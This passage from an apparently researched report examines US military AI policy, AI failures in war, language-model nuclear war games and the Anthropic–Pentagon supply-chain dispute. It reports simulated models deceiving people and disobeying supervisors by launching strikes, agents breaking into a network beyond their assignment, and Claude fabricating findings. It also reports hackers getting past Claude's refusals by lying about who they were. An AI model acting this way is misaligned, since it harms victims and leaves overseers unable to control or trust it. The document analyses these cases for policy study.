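| Program that attacks an enemy's computer network by itself | No | No |
| Language model that summarises intelligence reports | No | No |

The ship's gun is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed vessel against fast attacks and fires only at objects, not people. Similar exemptions apply to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and to non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act only on equipment.

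### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define that phrase. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 text again left it unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewrite a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. In an annotated copy of the directive, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, wrote that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it has been central to the American position in United Nations talks.

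The phrase doesn't require a person to approve every strike. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where a drone may search for targets and for how long. This reading is consistent with the directive, which requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. Allowing this makes sense for missile defence, where a human would often be too slow. It is harder to justify for a drone that searches a valley for six hours, because the commander can't know who will enter the valley during that time.

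### Testing, review and waivers

Engineers must first check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose. The Pentagon calls this verification and validation, which is unrelated to treaty verification. Testers then try the weapon during development and again under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. They must look for unexpected behaviour and weaknesses to cyberattack. If engineers change the software after the first round of operational tests, they must retest it to confirm that critical safety features still work.

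The directive requires the military to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than to the lowest possible level, while still achieving the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that commanders didn't intend to target. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

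Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. In the first review, the officials examine the design, the test plans and the risks to anyone who isn't a target. In the second, they need to see test results, trained operators, a monitoring system, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The weapon must go through both reviews again if later changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside its approval.

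In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers. The waiver doesn't apply to the separate section on testing, so the service that owns the weapon would still have to test it, but the senior reviewers would no longer have to check the results.

In May 2026 the Pentagon said that the directive needed updating, and NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for an update passed in September. Two late-October articles on the Pentagon's AI rules, from Military Times and the radio station KJZZ, mention no new version, but neither is about the directive, so they are only weak evidence that the 2023 version still stands.

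### AI outside the directive

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers software that points out targets to an operator if the software belongs to a weapon system, but it may not cover a separate program that ranks buildings for a planning staff. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

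For other military AI, the Pentagon's main policy is Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo added six "tenets" on matters such as oversight and testing, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

These documents have less force than the directive. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, quotes Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review, on the tenets' status: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The directive does require AI in weapons to be consistent with the principles and the 2022 plan. It doesn't require the same of decision-support systems, even if an officer will use their output to choose a target.

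Far more people now use this less regulated AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial generative models to its three million personnel. It had more than 800,000 users by 9 January, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* reports 1.5 million users in June, though ChatAI is a less established source.

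Much of this use is office work, such as helping service members draft personnel evaluations and medal citations, and a mistake in a medal citation harms nobody. But ChatAI also reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks for operational use. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Grok's developer, xAI, got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the military would have good reason to test the model thoroughly itself.

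According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Pentagon's usual answer is that leaders remain responsible for decisions. This assigns blame for a bad decision but doesn't help an officer notice that the software is wrong.

### The "AI-first" memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that directs the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil, and orders wider access to data and more computing power. A summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda.

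Hegseth kept Responsible AI but changed what it means. According to GAO's October review, *Artificial Intelligence*, it now includes his demand for models without suppliers' usage restrictions. The strategy also makes "objectivity" a main criterion for buying models and sets new deadlines for development. The department must measure how new AI affects its missions. This could encourage useful testing, but a tool can speed up a mission while making rare, serious errors that such a measure would miss.

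In a speech that month, Hegseth said that AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". This is close to the reasoning in the race models. But he had just complained about slow committees, so "alignment" could refer to agreement among Pentagon offices as easily as to the behaviour of AI models.

### What GAO found

GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and its officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common a problem is across the department.

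Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. This may be to their credit, since a team has to find a risk before it can reduce it. The four whose teams had identified none may be more worrying, unless their projects are simple or were too new for anyone to have looked. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

Four officials said their projects' requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", in the words KJZZ quotes. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports instead that no requirements in these four cases matched the tenets. On that reading, the requirements omitted the tenets rather than contradicted them. Even an omission can matter, because contractors build to the requirements and testers check against them.

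Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and three did not know. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, someone would have to decide this before fielding, but a decision-support system could enter service without that decision.

The same survey also found that all ten organisations had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and that nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies.

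The central office that is supposed to help the services and agencies is small. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. The department leaves most of the practical safety work to the services and agencies, but officials told GAO that better access to expertise would help them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the review, the Marine Corps said that it lacked Responsible AI tools on classified networks. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

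The department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four organisations said they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials blamed the gap on competing work, including guidance on generative AI. The council still has no charter. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from the 2022 plan were incomplete.

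GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, GAO told NPR. Pentagon officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was restructuring, which is a better reason to doubt that staffing will improve soon than a delay of only eight days.

GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth's January strategy, so the answers can't show that the strategy weakened safety work. Many of the problems are older. The council, for example, stopped meeting under the Biden administration.

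### Is military testing stricter than commercial testing?

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are stricter than anything in commercial developers' safety frameworks. Named officials outside the development team must approve the weapon twice, and testers must try it against an adversary working to defeat it. Commercial developers rarely submit their safety tests to independent review. They can also correct a model after release, but the damage from a missile that hits the wrong building can't be undone.

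Officers have their own reasons to want this safety work. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. Soldiers may also refuse to use a system they don't trust, which is why the Pentagon's 2022 plan presents Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption.

The argument that speed is eroding these standards rests mostly on changes in funding and staffing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its previous size, arguing that some of its functions were redundant. Under the directive, this office oversees standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether those weapons have passed. The services still run their own tests, but an independent check is valuable because they want the weapons they are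 testing.

The office may soon have much more to check. The Pentagon has asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion, more than 240 times as much. Even if Congress grants only a tenth of that, testers will face many more systems. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) identified another weakness, which is that the Pentagon does not require its staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing requirements worked. As a result, one team may repeat another's mistake.

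The evidence for the worry about capacity is stronger than the evidence that the Pentagon has lowered its formal standards for weapons. The Pentagon hasn't published enough test results for outsiders to know how often programmes meet those standards. For general-purpose models, it is doubtful that even the military's written requirements are stricter than commercial practice, because its strictest rules don't apply to these models.

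### What Congress and presidents have added

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it, so some members of Congress want firmer rules in law. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers under the directive. It also orders a team to develop a common way of assessing the AI models the department uses, and a steering committee to study the military implications of much more advanced AI. The assessments could partly fill the gap for general-purpose models, depending on what the team tests and whether a poor result can keep a model out of service.

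Proposals for the fiscal 2027 act go further. One would require reporting of AI incidents, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed rules for autonomous weapons. Incident reports would be especially useful for decision-support systems, because their failures are easy to mistake for human error.

In a letter of 21 September, Democratic Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly concerned that the Pentagon was putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, raised a similar concern in May 2025, saying that the department often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

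President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI came closest to covering the systems that the directive leaves out. Its companion framework banned certain uses, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For uses it called high-impact, it required agencies to assess risks, test the AI in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. President Trump's NSPM-11 now sets policy on the same subject and gives more weight to fast adoption.

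### Britain's broader rule

Britain's Ministry of Defence took a different approach in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, not only in weapons, so it covers a program that ranks targets or predicts when an engine will fail, even if that program never controls a weapon. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI, and teams have to consider ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life.

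This closes the largest gap in the American directive, but a rule that covers both a maintenance tool and a targeting system has to let teams scale their checks to the risk, so a team could underrate the risk of its own project. The American directive allows less discretion because it names the officials who must approve a weapon and the evidence they need. Britain also hasn't published a survey like GAO's, so outsiders can read its rules but know less about whether anyone follows them.

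## What goes wrong when armed forces or hostile actors use poorly tested AI?

Military AI can fail because conditions differ from those its makers expected, people trust it too much, an enemy deceives it, or it does something its operator did not intend. Two opposing systems might also push a crisis towards war. Combat data and accident inquiries document some of these failures, but the evidence on escalation comes almost entirely from simulations.

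### Unfamiliar conditions

The American military plans many of its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for AI software, so Maven may be more accurate now.

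An average score can mislead officers about a system like this. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that it is right 75% of the time in clear conditions and 30% of the time in bad ones. If a third of the test images show bad conditions, it scores 60%. In a winter campaign where two-thirds of the images show bad conditions, it scores 45%. The Pentagon requires realistic testing of weapons, which should expose such a drop, but a separate planning tool may not have to meet that requirement.

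### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly probably wasn't working. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide.

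In the second case, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew was told only to make its launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews worked with largely automatic procedures and had learned to trust the software. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

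More testing alone might not have saved the aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, found that the system had misclassified targets in earlier operational tests. The Army neither corrected the problem in software upgrades nor prepared crews for it.

### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that come from automation bias. An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert. People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

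Their experiment in May 2025 involved 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military education may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers who completed a short survey for a tiny amount of course credit, with nobody's life at stake.

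*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger Israeli study that Schneier publicized in *AI for Military Support* (2026), found too little trust rather than too much. Researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. They distrusted it less when the system explained its recommendations.

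Both studies weaken the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But neither reproduces a week of rapid strikes, and both mainly test how people react to a recommendation, so they provide less evidence about errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A system that does well in tests may therefore make its users less alert to its rare mistakes.

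Some apparent over-reliance on AI may be the result of policy. Early reports from Gaza said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, training operators to be more sceptical would have changed little.

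### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives Bloomberg's figure of 123 children killed, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

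The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account depends on officials who described it to reporters. They largely agree that the original error was in American databases, which still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility because it stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images had shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the attack. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst recorded some of the changes as early as 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

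A UN-backed fact-finding mission also examined the strike and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not legally binding or a court verdict.

The role of AI is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets.

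In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. According to the officials it cites, some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also had little time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the number of people working on civilian protection. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

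These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong record in the database, and others may have missed it because they thought the software would catch it, which would be an error of omission. The public record doesn't show whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, how highly either ranked it, or how long anyone reviewed it. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. The New Indian Express rightly stresses that no published evidence shows an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

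AI can also multiply ordinary mistakes by speeding up target selection. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If a slow process picks 100 targets and 2% of the records are wrong, it produces two mistaken strikes. A faster process that halves the error rate but picks 1,000 targets produces ten. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats this growth in scale as a separate problem from how people respond to recommendations, and Lawfare makes a similar argument about Minab.

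### Nuclear war games with language models

Research on whether language models escalate conflicts grew quickly after Rivera and colleagues published a study of simulated wars in 2024. In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

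Both players moved simultaneously on every turn. Each announced an intention and then picked one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit.

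The 95% figure may overstate how often the models fired weapons. Payne counts every action at or above the level of tactical use, and one of the higher levels is a threat of strategic attack. A game could therefore count even if its most extreme move was only a threat.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but Gemini chose it in only one. In the other two, the accident rule raised a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that both games ended immediately, so neither player could respond to the mistake. Payne discloses these accidents, though in some footnotes he still describes GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

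Later work suggests that the design of the game accounts for some of the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game, run by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in which AI players could write any move. The two sides avoided war in the first version, and again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The analysts ran each version just a few times, and they don't know whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

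Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used many more trials but a simpler task. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

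The models' answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

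The models in this benchmark answered one question at a time and faced no opponent, so it doesn't replicate Payne's games. Still, its results make it seem unlikely that all models are ready to use nuclear weapons. The results also show no simple national divide, since the most escalatory model, GLM, and the least, ERNIE, are both Chinese.

None of these experiments can show what a real government would do. Real leaders can consult allies, ask for more intelligence and delay, and they and their families might die in the war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little evidence about human command. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have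 said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The experiments are more useful as a warning about relying on models for advice. A staff officer who asks a model once and gets a moderate answer might have got a nuclear threat by asking the same question again. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether experts would be more consistent.

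### Deception by the enemy

Camouflage is the simplest way to fool a targeting system. One interviewee in Ukraine told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a system trained to detect approaching people. Engineers spent days training it on US Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. This is an anecdote about an early system, but it shows that an opponent may not need to know much about AI to defeat such a system.

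An enemy can also corrupt the data a system takes in. Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that adversarial data can distort a military system's decisions in unpredictable ways. The hijacking tests on AI agents make this plausible for language models, but armed forces have published almost nothing about such attacks in war.

### Acting outside orders

The second Patriot shootdown is an old example of a weapon firing without an order from its crew. Language models could fail less predictably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models deceived people without being told to and disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not eliminate these behaviors.

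Such simulations can't show how often this would happen in the field. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is stronger evidence that models can go beyond their assignment on real networks, although it happened during an evaluation, not a military operation. No armed force has publicly reported a language model acting against its commander's orders in combat.

### Espionage with a commercial model

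In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers broke into a small number of the organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

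The hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude, which was trained to refuse harmful requests and was monitored by Anthropic, but the hackers misled the model about who they were and why they wanted its help. Monitoring worked better than the refusals. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, then spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts and notifying victims. By then some intrusions had succeeded. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier could have noticed the campaign.

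Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up login details, which slowed the hackers down. A more reliable model would have helped them more. Most of this account comes from Anthropic alone, and outside security researchers complained that the company published too little technical detail for them to check its claims.

Other state-linked groups have used commercial and open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had targeted government bodies with malware that relied on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model. It linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence. In February 2026 Google reported that APT31, a Chinese group, had used its Gemini model to help plan cyberattacks on American organisations. Google said it had disabled the group's accounts and had not yet seen such groups achieve a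 breakthrough with AI. AI carried out most of GTG-1002's campaign but assisted with only part of the operation in these two cases.

### Faulty systems and harmful uses

One way to tell whether a harm was caused by missing safety work or by the use itself is to ask whether it would still have happened if the system had done exactly what its operators wanted.

| Case | Would the harm remain? | What might have prevented it |
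|---|---|---|
| Patriot shootdowns | No | Better classification, action on earlier test results, different crew training |
| Minab school strike | Probably not, if commanders believed the target was military | Current data, connected databases, more time and staff for review |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Yes, and probably more of it | Stronger safeguards and faster detection |
| Deepfakes made to deceive or repress people | Yes | Refusal to supply or use the tool |
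| Nuclear threats advised by a model told to win | Possibly | A different goal, repeated testing, independent human judgment |

The Patriot deaths are the clearest case of missing safety work, although part of the failure was not responding to known test results. At Minab, the known failures lie mainly in data and procedure, and nobody outside the investigation can say to what extent better-tested AI would have helped. In espionage and repression, the operator intends the harm and so has no reason to add safety work, but a supplier can do safety work that blocks such use.

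Reducing one kind of harm can increase the other. Making a model more accurate and obedient would reduce accidental strikes, but it would also make the model more useful to a government that wants to attack people it shouldn't. An army might also strike more often with such a model, and some of those strikes would still kill civilians.

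## Can a developer hold a military customer to its conditions?

A developer that objects to some military uses of its model can forbid them in the contract, train the model to refuse them, or decline to sell. Anthropic insisted on two restrictions in its Pentagon terms, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. The court held that a developer can "manipulate" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, which could affect safety training more widely.

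### How the dispute began

The most detailed public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

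The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, giving Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then a contract worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

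Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had changed what surveillance could achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in them, given the harm a mistake might cause.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

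Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred all companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He later told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro,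 according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

### One dispute under two laws

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The rulings differ mostly because the statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

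| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the motive be bad? | Yes | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
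| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost 2–1 on 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial dealings with the company. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

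The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which heard the other case, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

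The two courts also disagreed about retaliation. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas observed that the Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic during the years it campaigned for AI safety, and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a weaker one of Hegseth's wider boycott, which covered work unrelated to the military.

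On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", The Vanguard USA reports. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request. The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

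Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the September ruling still stood as of late November.

### Can safety training be "manipulation"?

The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal could deny the Pentagon a function it wants. RedState reports that Katsas called this a "certainty", not just a risk, because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motive was irrelevant under this statute.

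The ruling doesn't depend on Anthropic being able to interfere with a model in use. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that training alone could create the risk, even if the company has no access after delivery.

Henderson thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversion or deception, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

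Her objection seems strong, because every software maker decides how its product works. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, which could count as a risk of "denying" access. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also criticises the ruling's breadth, though CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

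The statute also requires the defence secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. But the majority applied these requirements leniently. It let the Pentagon make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude system by system, and it treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless.

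The main consequence for safety work is that the definition doesn't separate a political restriction from an ordinary safeguard. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and a military laboratory needs answers to design protective suits. The refusal denies the laboratory a function. Something similar happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

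The same reasoning could apply to behaviour that armed forces value. A developer that trains a model to stop and ask when an instruction is ambiguous is also arranging how the model operates. The Pentagon is unlikely to object to that, but under the majority's definition the only difference is what the Pentagon wants.

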